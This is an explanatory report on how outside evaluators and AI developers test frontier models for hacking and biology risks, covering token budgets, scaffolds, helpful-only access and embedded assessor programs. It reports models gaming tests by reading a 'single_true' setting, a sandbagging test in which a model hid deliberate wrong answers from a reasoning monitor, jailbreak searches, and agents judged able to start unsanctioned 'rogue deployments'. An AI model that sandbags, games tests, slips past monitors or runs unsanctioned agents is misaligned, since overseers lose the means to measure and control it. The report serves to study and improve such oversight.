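Outside hacking, the results vary. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public tests. The models made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback on whether their answers were correct and five without. The table shows the average gain when the compute budget rose from the top of the range typical of published tests to the study's limit.

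| Test | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
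| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two average gains above 11 points have wide spreads, ±11.0 points for FrontierMath and ±10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam, which are almost as large as the gains themselves. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks in this study, so a single problem could noticeably change its result.

The gains in software are small partly because published tests already allow millions of tokens. AISI reports that scores on the same two software tests rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so an outside tester whose rate limit forces a budget of 1 million tokens would lose much more than the table suggests. HealthBench scores, by contrast, hardly moved even when the budget grew more than 600-fold.

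McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the best one. Compared with counting only the first answer, this added between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it was not. The 25.2-point gain is realistic for an attacker who can run an exploit and see whether it works, but less so for someone with a biological protocol, who would need a laboratory to test it.

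The researchers also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total token budget. Ten attempts raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. A tester with a fixed token budget can therefore get quite different scores from the same model, depending on how they divide the budget between attempts.

Two other studies found smaller effects. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that much larger budgets brought one unnamed model only negligible gains on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. However, its limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens were well below the range in which AISI saw its late successes. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that Cybench scores rose with spending but scores on a test of defending networks did not. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best result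 on the defense test at a lower cost than some other models.

On METR's software tasks, giving Claude Opus 4.5 32 million tokens instead of 8 million in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. AISI cites METR's results as a sign that the gains from larger token budgets may not extend to all software work. One plausible explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can keep searching and can tell whether it has succeeded, as in a capture-the-flag exercise.

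### Older and newer models

The most useful kind of elicitation has changed as models have improved. In METR's 2024 experiment, GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, so a tighter cap than AISI uses today would have lowered their scores only slightly. Training the model to follow instructions and act as an agent made the largest difference, and developers now do this before outsiders get access to a model. Outside testers today therefore probably gain less from basic training, and lose more from a token cap, than the 2024 results suggest.

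Repeated short attempts have become less useful for the strongest models. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, the benefit of splitting a budget across ten attempts fell with newer models on all five tests. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who reuses a method that suited older models could therefore underestimate what newer ones can do.

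Tests can also become too easy to show a gain. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow hacking set, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. A larger budget could hardly raise those scores, but it might still raise scores a lot on harder tasks.

The fine-tuning evidence is the most out of date. The models in the password and unlearning studies were small even at the time, and gpt-oss-120b was weaker than OpenAI's o3. None of these studies includes a comparable experiment on the strongest closed models of 2026, because only the developers of those models can train them without restriction.

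None of the studies varied the testing window, for example by giving one team three days and another a month with the same new model. They measure how much particular techniques add once someone has them working. A team with three days might not get any of them working, or it might choose effective ones and miss little of the model's capability.

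## Comparing outside tests with developers' own tests of the same models

System cards sometimes report a developer's own tests beside an outsider's tests of the same model. The two sides usually pick different tasks, so these comparisons are not controlled, but they give some idea of what outsiders miss. The table covers hacking tests of three models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from July 2026. A turn is one exchange between the model and its tools, and a dash means the published accounts give no detail.

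| Model and tester | Version | Scaffold | Attempts and limits | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, OpenAI | — | Codex with up to 64 subagents and web access | Runs of up to 41 hours | Off for some benchmarks | Broke into a hardened browser and operating system |
| Astra, Irregular | — | No internet access | — | — | Solved 86 of 226 challenges, no fully hardened target |
| Opus 5, Anthropic | — | The benchmark's own, slightly adjusted | 10 attempts per browser flaw, 300 turns each | Off | Weaker than Claude Mythos 5 |
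| Opus 5, AISI | Early checkpoints | — | 10 attempts at one network, 100 million tokens each | — | Similar to Claude Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5, OpenAI | — | Linux computer with hacking tools | 16 attempts per challenge, 30 per network | — | Similar to o3 |
| GPT-5, Pattern Labs | — | Techniques meant to maximize ability | Several attempts, 50 turns each | — | Better than o3 |

None of the six accounts gives the total working time or describes fine-tuning the model on hacking tasks to raise its score. Nobody estimated how much effort users would put in, so the effort ratio cannot be calculated for any of these tests.

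The ratio of outside to inside testing effort is hard to calculate, because equal numbers of attempts are poor evidence of equal effort. For Opus 5, AISI made ten attempts at its main simulated network and Anthropic made ten at each browser flaw. Each AISI attempt could use 100 million tokens on a 32-step attack, while Anthropic limited each attempt to 300 turns on a single flaw and gave no token count.

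### Three pairs of hacking tests

OpenAI got stronger results from Astra than the outside tester did. Under OpenAI's risk policy, a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. To test this, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system, along with standard research tools. They supervised the runs but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra completed its 41-hour attack on the browser and also gained extra privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

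Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the outside test. The largest set of tasks, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in a database system, a mobile device and a browser's JavaScript engine. In the browser challenge, however, Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such an attack. Astra solved none of the hardest "Elite" challenges and did not break into any fully hardened target.

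On Irregular's results alone, Astra would probably not have met OpenAI's definition of Critical. The two companies' results may differ because OpenAI put more effort into its tests, with long runs, web access and many subagents. Irregular's hardened systems may also have been tougher targets than OpenAI's. Irregular credited OpenAI with allowing a test of some depth and did not complain of short access.

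Anthropic and AISI reached different conclusions about how Opus 5 compares with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026. Anthropic found Opus 5 clearly weaker at writing exploits. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced a full exploit in 131 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5 in 221. AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, in eight of ten attempts. On a newer network with basic defences, it got one step further than any earlier model but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5.

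Both findings could be right. AISI's networks contain weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so a model can get far without writing a difficult exploit. But Anthropic also found that Opus 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 (33.7% against 47.0%) on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks built by Irregular, so the type of task does not explain the whole disagreement. AISI's use of early checkpoints does not explain it either, because that should make Opus 5 look weaker.

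Pattern Labs, an outside tester, found an improvement in GPT-5 that OpenAI's own tests did not show. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main reasoning model performed about as well as the older o3 on hacking challenges and simulated networks. Without hints, it solved none of five networks in 30 attempts at each. In Pattern Labs' tests, the same model solved several challenges that o3 had failed and did better than o3 on those that both could solve.

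OpenAI's own results suggest that its set-up did not bring out everything GPT-5 could do. A smaller version, GPT-5-thinking-mini, solved one of the networks twice. OpenAI thought the smaller model probably did better because the larger model's attempts were usually shorter. If a larger model scores lower because it stops early, prompting it to continue may raise its score.

Anthropic tried such a prompt on Opus 5 in half of the model's attempts at ExploitBench, a test that divides the exploitation of browser flaws into 16 stages. Whenever the model stopped early, the scaffold prompted it to keep trying. The average rose from 9.62 stages to 10.14. The gain is small, but adding the prompt takes almost no staff time.

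Neither OpenAI nor Pattern Labs considered GPT-5 a serious cyber risk, so their disagreement did not affect the conclusion.

### The same biology test, run twice

SecureBio and OpenAI both gave Astra the Virology Capabilities Test, which allows a closer comparison. OpenAI reported a score of 55.78% and SecureBio reported 57.8%, but SecureBio left out refused questions while OpenAI included them.

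OpenAI also published a score of 63.11%, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. If the lower score of 55.78% counts them all as wrong, Astra refused 63.11 − 55.78 = 7.33% of the questions. Leaving those out gives 55.78 ÷ 0.9267 = 60.2%, which is 2.4 points higher than SecureBio's result. The difference may be chance, because SecureBio's scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points when it ran the same test on GPT-5 ten times. SecureBio may also have had a different checkpoint. So on a fixed set of questions, testing from outside made little or no difference to the score.

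OpenAI's scoring method also shows how testers without a helpful-only model can reduce the effect of refusals on their results. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% with refusals counted as correct. Only the second score passed the expert level of 80%. Counting refusals as correct gives a cautious upper figure for that set-up, and any outsider who can detect refusals can calculate it. The method is of little use for long tasks that the model refuses to start, because it would count nearly all of them as successes.

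### Developers' structural advantages

Developers can test many checkpoints during training, whereas outsiders usually get one or two near the end. Testing many checkpoints helps developers find faulty tests as well as follow a model's progress. In one OpenAI test, the model had to identify which of five proteins bind to a target, without being told that only one does. Some checkpoints worked this out from a setting whose name included "single_true". OpenAI found the problem in the transcripts and retired the test.

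Developers also know what a model has been trained on. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after the end of Astra's training data. Outsiders can do the same if the developer tells them the cutoff date, but they need time to build the tasks.

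Knowing how a model was trained also helps developers test it with tools. OpenAI's staff could look up which tool formats the company had trained o1 to use. METR did not know the formats, and gave this as one reason why o1's score in its tests might be too low.

Developers always have access to helpful-only versions of their own models, but these do not always score higher than the ordinary versions. SecureBio received a helpful-only version of GPT-5, which scored 37.7% on the virology test, compared with 41.4% for the ordinary version. On a test about human pathogens, it scored 42.9%, compared with 53.7%. Refusals were rare or absent on these tests, so removing them could do little to raise scores. On SecureBio's longer biology tasks, the ordinary version with its safeguards refused every prompt, so only the helpful-only version produced a measurement. Testers who can get both versions should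 therefore run both.

The difference in computing power is probably the hardest for outsiders to overcome. In one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra, OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, equal to about 1,190 chips running for a week. That figure covers only the model under attack, not the models attacking it. OpenAI's attackers could also read Astra's reasoning and the internal safety policies. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

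The four private companies that attacked the safeguards found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. That could mean their access was too limited to find one, or that OpenAI had already fixed the weaknesses before they tested.

Staff also use new models in their own work long before release. Anthropic relied mainly on this experience when it judged that Claude Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers. It also drew on outside tests, including one in which the model tried to rediscover five insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. The model found four, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 found two. Anthropic described the outside work as "severely time constrained", because the length of each experiment limited how many the model could run. With more time, the model might have found the fifth insight, though overconfidence and poor testing of its ideas also held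 it back.

### Weak tests by developers

These advantages help only when a developer uses them. In 2025, people including staff told the Financial Times that testing at OpenAI had become rushed, and critics had already objected to the company's tests of o1.

The blogger thezvi objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that many of the scores OpenAI published with o1 in December 2024 came from a different version of the model. On several tests, the version labeled "o1" did worse than the older o1-preview. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon confirmed that the company had run its risk tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions, and said the released model was better in every meaningful way.

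The blogger thezvi also thought the scores were too low to be a fair measure even of the earlier checkpoint. OpenAI had said that it aimed to test the "worst known case" with custom training, scaffolds and prompts, but thezvi suspected that o1 had failed many tasks for trivial reasons, as METR had found in its own tests. This part of the criticism is plausible but less certain, because METR's estimate that about 70% of o1's failures were spurious applies to METR's tasks and scaffold. Nobody outside OpenAI could count the spurious failures in OpenAI's tests.

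Outsiders can also have better tools for a particular test. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold as well as a scaffold METR had developed for long tasks. It estimated a time horizon of less than an hour with Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in its main results. METR could not run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain. It suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a somewhat different kind of work. If OpenAI had used only Codex on METR's tasks, it would probably have underestimated the model.

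Government testers can call on specialists a company may not have. For the joint test of o1, US AISI asked cyber experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to read the model's transcripts and comment on how realistic the tasks were.

### Assurances in place of effort

Outside testers who cannot repeat a developer's work can ask the developer about it. METR's checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max links each assumption behind its risk assessment to a statement from OpenAI. OpenAI said that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. It also said that the abilities METR measured were in line with the computing power used in training, and that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

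No amount of work on a scaffold would give an outsider some of these answers, such as how a developer trained the model or what its staff saw in their own tests. The answers can also spare a tester from having to rediscover the best known technique.

But a developer can give assurances only about what it knows. If OpenAI's staff had done little elicitation, they could truthfully say that they knew of no technique that made a drastic difference. The statement could also be true if several techniques each made a moderate difference that added up to a large one. METR took the statements on trust, although its trial of the Codex scaffold partly checked whether OpenAI's tools would have given a higher score.

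As with GPT-5, METR could accept these gaps because its result was far below the level that would have worried it. It calculated that removing seven faulty tasks and counting cheating as success would raise the time horizon to 5 hours 15 minutes, about twice the main estimate. METR thought that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. The main estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than seven to overturn the conclusion, so an assurance only had to show that an error of that size was unlikely.

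In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The test does not show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but it does make "we have seen no sandbagging" weaker evidence for Astra than it was for earlier models.

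### Tests repeated after release

Repeating a test after a model's release can show whether the early score was too low. The comparison isolates the effect of elicitation only if the model, tasks and scoring all stay the same, which is rare.

| Model | Test | Early result | Later result | Known change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Newer checkpoint |
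| Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Not solved | 3 of 10 | Newer checkpoint |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | — |
| ChatGPT agent | Simple Privilege Escalation | 0 of 16 | 1 of 30 | More attempts |

The early results for Mythos Preview are from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the later ones are from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI attributed the stronger results to the newer checkpoint. The improvement on The Last Ones alone could be luck. If both checkpoints were equally able and solved that network nine times in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, makes a real improvement more likely.

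These results show that an outsider who tests an early checkpoint can underestimate the final model, even if they test that checkpoint well. They therefore provide little evidence about whether AISI's first test was thorough enough.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones twice in the first set of ten attempts. AISI's later figures list three successes. A difference of one success is too small to interpret.

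The clearest example of added effort is the repeated test of ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI model that operates a computer. OpenAI first gave the model 16 attempts at a small simulated network, and it never succeeded. When OpenAI later allowed 30 attempts, the model succeeded once. If the true success rate is 1 in 30, a test with 16 attempts misses the ability (29/30)¹⁶ = 58% of the time, so OpenAI's own first test was too small to detect it reliably.

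Scores can also change because testers correct their methods. Anthropic changed some earlier results on Cybench after it found that its grading had marked successful answers as wrong. OpenAI updated its scoring and software for ExploitBench, which slightly raised scores overall. A reader comparing old and new scores could mistake either change for better elicitation.

Some testers limit their effort on purpose. When AISI measures time horizons for hacking, it keeps its cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold so that it can compare new models with old ones. It says this understates what models can do. A longer testing window would not change scores capped for this reason.

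No tester in these repeats had months to improve the scaffold for an unchanged checkpoint, which would be the most direct way to measure how much testers miss in a short window.

### Whether outsiders need a margin of their own

If developers are better placed to bring out a model's full ability, they could run the tests that provide the overload margin while outsiders check their work. Pipeline testing works roughly this way, with the operator pressurizing the pipe and the regulator asking for the records.

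Anthropic already reports some outside tests as cross-checks. It wrote in its Mythos 5 system card that METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research. It reported the same kind of agreement for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. A cross-check takes much less effort than a full test, and it can expose a scoring error or a misleading report. SecureBio's virology result provided such a check on OpenAI's, and the two scores nearly matched once refusals were treated the same way.

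Agreement between outside and developer tests is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability when the outside test would have missed it anyway. Suppose OpenAI had skipped its long runs on Astra and reported that the model could not break into hardened systems. Irregular's results would have appeared to confirm this false conclusion. A weaker outside test can reveal an easily found ability that the developer overlooked, but it cannot rule out abilities that are harder to find.

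Outside testers also can't check a margin that the developer hasn't stated, and none of the developers' tests in the first table comes with an estimate of what attackers would do. Anthropic stated that it ran ExploitBench without a custom scaffold designed to raise scores, though a determined attacker might well build one. It did extend the time limit from 5 to 12 hours so that slow runs could finish.

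Outside testers also need access to the final version of a model's safeguards. OpenAI said its own outside red-teaming had confirmed that GPT-5.5's final safeguards blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Because AISI could not check this, Transformer concluded that the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim alone.

Developers can also decide who checks their work. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had been allowed to test Mythos 5. METR did test Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic's work had some outside check, but METR's findings on AI research cannot replace AISI's tests of hacking.

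The cross-check argument is strongest when a developer publishes its set-up in detail and outsiders can rerun a sample of the tests on the final model. Even then, outsiders should add some tasks of their own. Rerunning OpenAI's hacking tests on GPT-5 would probably have reproduced the finding that the model was no better than o3. Pattern Labs showed the improvement by using different challenges.

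## Rules and pilot programs that give testers more time or access

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, Appendix 3.4 treats giving testers "at least 20 business days" with a model as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. They take these risks to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

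Twenty business days is four weeks, longer than nearly every testing window on public record. In the earlier example schedule, a tester would have time for seven rounds of improvement, instead of one in a 7-day window.

The commitment has limited force because it applies only to companies that sign the Code, and the word "most" allows exceptions. Charnock and colleagues describe the 20 days as required in some passages and only as appropriate in others, and they note that the Code is open to interpretation. The Act behind the Code is binding. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's market access and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). But a signatory that gave testers ten days could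 still argue that its model was an exception.

The Code's provisions on access are less definite. Measure 3.5 requires that outsiders who monitor a model after its release get access to the versions with the fewest safeguards and to the model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that testers should probably get the same access before release, because the security risks are similar. This reading is reasonable, but it means the case for helpful-only access before release depends partly on a rule about monitoring after release.

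AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. It calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It recommends giving testers system prompts, information about training, earlier internal results and known weaknesses when relevant. It also recommends letting testers fine-tune a model if its users can, which would help testers match users' effort on that one technique. The standard is voluntary, and a developer and a tester may disagree about what access is sufficient.

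In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

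The American framework allows windows of "up to 30 days", so a three-day window would qualify. Even the full 30 calendar days, about 21 business days, is roughly the shortest window that the European Code treats as appropriate for most tests. The framework gives access to the government but not to nonprofits such as METR. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) suggests that the public will not soon learn how much time government testers get, or whether they can use helpful-only versions.

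### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it. They match these levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This matching is their own interpretation, not an official one.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
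|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inputs and outputs, checkpoints, helpful-only version, raw reasoning, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, log-probabilities, sampling controls, responses of safety filters | Connections to tools and data, methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
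| 3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with the tester's own training objective, the filters themselves | Contents of datasets, scaffold design, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

Even the first level would let most testers put a good deal more effort into elicitation, because it gives them four weeks and a helpful-only model. The second level adds fine-tuning, which has recovered hidden abilities that prompts missed. Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly provide the second level today. As of January 2026, they had found no company that gave outsiders more than 20 business days, and no outside tester who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

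The order of the levels does not always match what a capability tester needs most. Scaffold design appears only at the third level, although OpenAI's set-up guide for Codex shows that a developer can help testers with scaffolds without giving them access to the model's internals.

The levels also don't include a token budget or minimum rate limit, so a developer could meet the time requirement and still give testers too few runs.

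### Assessments of whole companies

METR has begun to assess developers as well as individual models. METR (2025) announced that it planned to assess periodically whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. The first assessment ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026, and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes it as "entity-based rather than model-specific", which means METR can repeat it on a schedule without waiting for a model release.

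Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company, then a public report on all four.

METR examined whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

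This assessment added some capability testing, because METR ran tests on models outsiders could not otherwise use. The four-week period matches the Code's 20 business days, but METR had to divide its effort between four companies and several subjects. The assessment's executive summary mentions neither fine-tuning nor helpful-only models. Most of the new information was about the companies, such as how well their monitoring worked.

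Unlike some of METR's earlier agreements, this one did not let companies approve the public report. Companies could still redact or anonymize their non-public information, and a company could have withdrawn before approving its disclosures without the public finding out. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected its choices. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but a company that dislikes this report may decline to take part in the next one.

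A later assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that the redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

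METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came from the same project. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data, so this is a case where deeper access led an outsider to disagree with a developer.

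Information of this kind can partly replace elicitation. A developer can learn from its own staff's experience whether a model speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already relied on such experience for Claude Mythos Preview. Staff experience reveals much less about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, because few employees have tried to use it for that.

### The argument for testing earlier

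Apollo Research warns that a test of the final checkpoint can come too late, a problem that a longer testing window would not solve. Its example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Apollo, that incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it.

Apollo wants developers to host embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company with access equivalent to an employee's, for two reasons besides models' awareness of being tested. First, a misaligned model could do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for instance by starting a rogue deployment or tampering with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company as much as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to a warning. A tester who has only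 the finished model cannot examine how the developer uses its models internally or how it manages these risks.

The argument is convincing for risks that arise inside the company. If a model causes harm there in May, a tester who receives it in June is too late, whether the testing window is three days or 20. The argument is weaker for misuse by the public, because criminals can't use a model before its release unless they steal it. A thorough test of the final version before release still comes in time to stop them, and earlier tests could miss abilities that the model gains in its last weeks of training.

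Early access can still improve a later capability test, because a tester who has worked with several checkpoints can build and debug a scaffold before the final version arrives. Whether embedded programs provide that benefit depends on what testers are allowed to work on.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR what it called employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) linked the move to a commitment the company had made the month before and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic said some safety-relevant information is too sensitive to publish, so it would share that information with evaluators and let them report their conclusions.

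EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. It compared the arrangement to bank examiners working permanently inside the largest banks.

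METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified. These terms restrict Anthropic more than the terms for the assessment METR published in November, which let the company redact any non-public information.

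This program could do more for capability elicitation than any other embedded program. METR's staff could learn which scaffolds and prompts work best from the people who built them, and could work with a model for months before its release. But Anthropic has not announced that METR can fine-tune models or will have a computing budget for its capability tests. METR's stated interest is in loss of control. The recommendations to developers in its proposal cover misalignment, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI speeds up AI research, none of which tests whether a model can help with biological weapons.

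Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that access alone is not enough, and that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. An embedded assessment is hard to repeat because nobody outside the company can see the same evidence.

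### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors in September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan for outsiders to examine the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it manages a given risk adequately. Assessors would also use grey-box access to attack its safeguards and see whether they stop the model from helping with cyberattacks and biological threats. The company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

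In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations. The table lists the main terms, and a dash means the published accounts give no figure.

| Assessor | Length and staff | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, researchers, computing |
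| METR | — | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect misaligned behaviour | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | — | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals, which Goodfire analyzes with its own software |

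These pilots provide far more time than an ordinary test. Six people working for four months put in about 500 person-days, while the same six would have put in 18 if they had all worked the full three days of Apollo's window on GPT-6 Astra. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will spend its time on whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Tests of hacking or biology are outside the published scope, though even a tenth of the pilot's person-days would give them nearly three times what six people could have put in during the three-day window.

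The "elicitation experiments" mentioned in METR's agreement are meant to find misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, according to the OpenAI description quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR may choose its priorities within that training run. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Both projects could improve oversight considerably without making the next score on a hacking test more complete.

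*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets out the terms of a six-week pilot that is due to start in early December 2026. Transluce's team will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and can run some of its own tests. It can also ask for more access, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI will pay for the computing but not for the team's work. A fuller assessment should follow in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details.

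Goodfire studies what happens inside neural networks. Its agreement with OpenAI comes closest to the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues had not seen used on a closed model. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If so, OpenAI may learn more about its models, but the public gets little independent evidence about them.

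#### What assessors can publish

In 2025, OpenAI's contracts required testers to get its written approval before publishing. Under the new terms, assessors control their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI cannot ask it to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

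Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The limit on publishing protects readers from rumours but gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in conversations.

Transluce cannot publish any results on internal-only models, even though these models are the main reason for embedding assessors. OpenAI's 2025 contracts likewise treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, so someone outside the company's management will see the full findings. For the public report, Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions, which should make them easier to compare with those of other testers.

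#### Critics of the program

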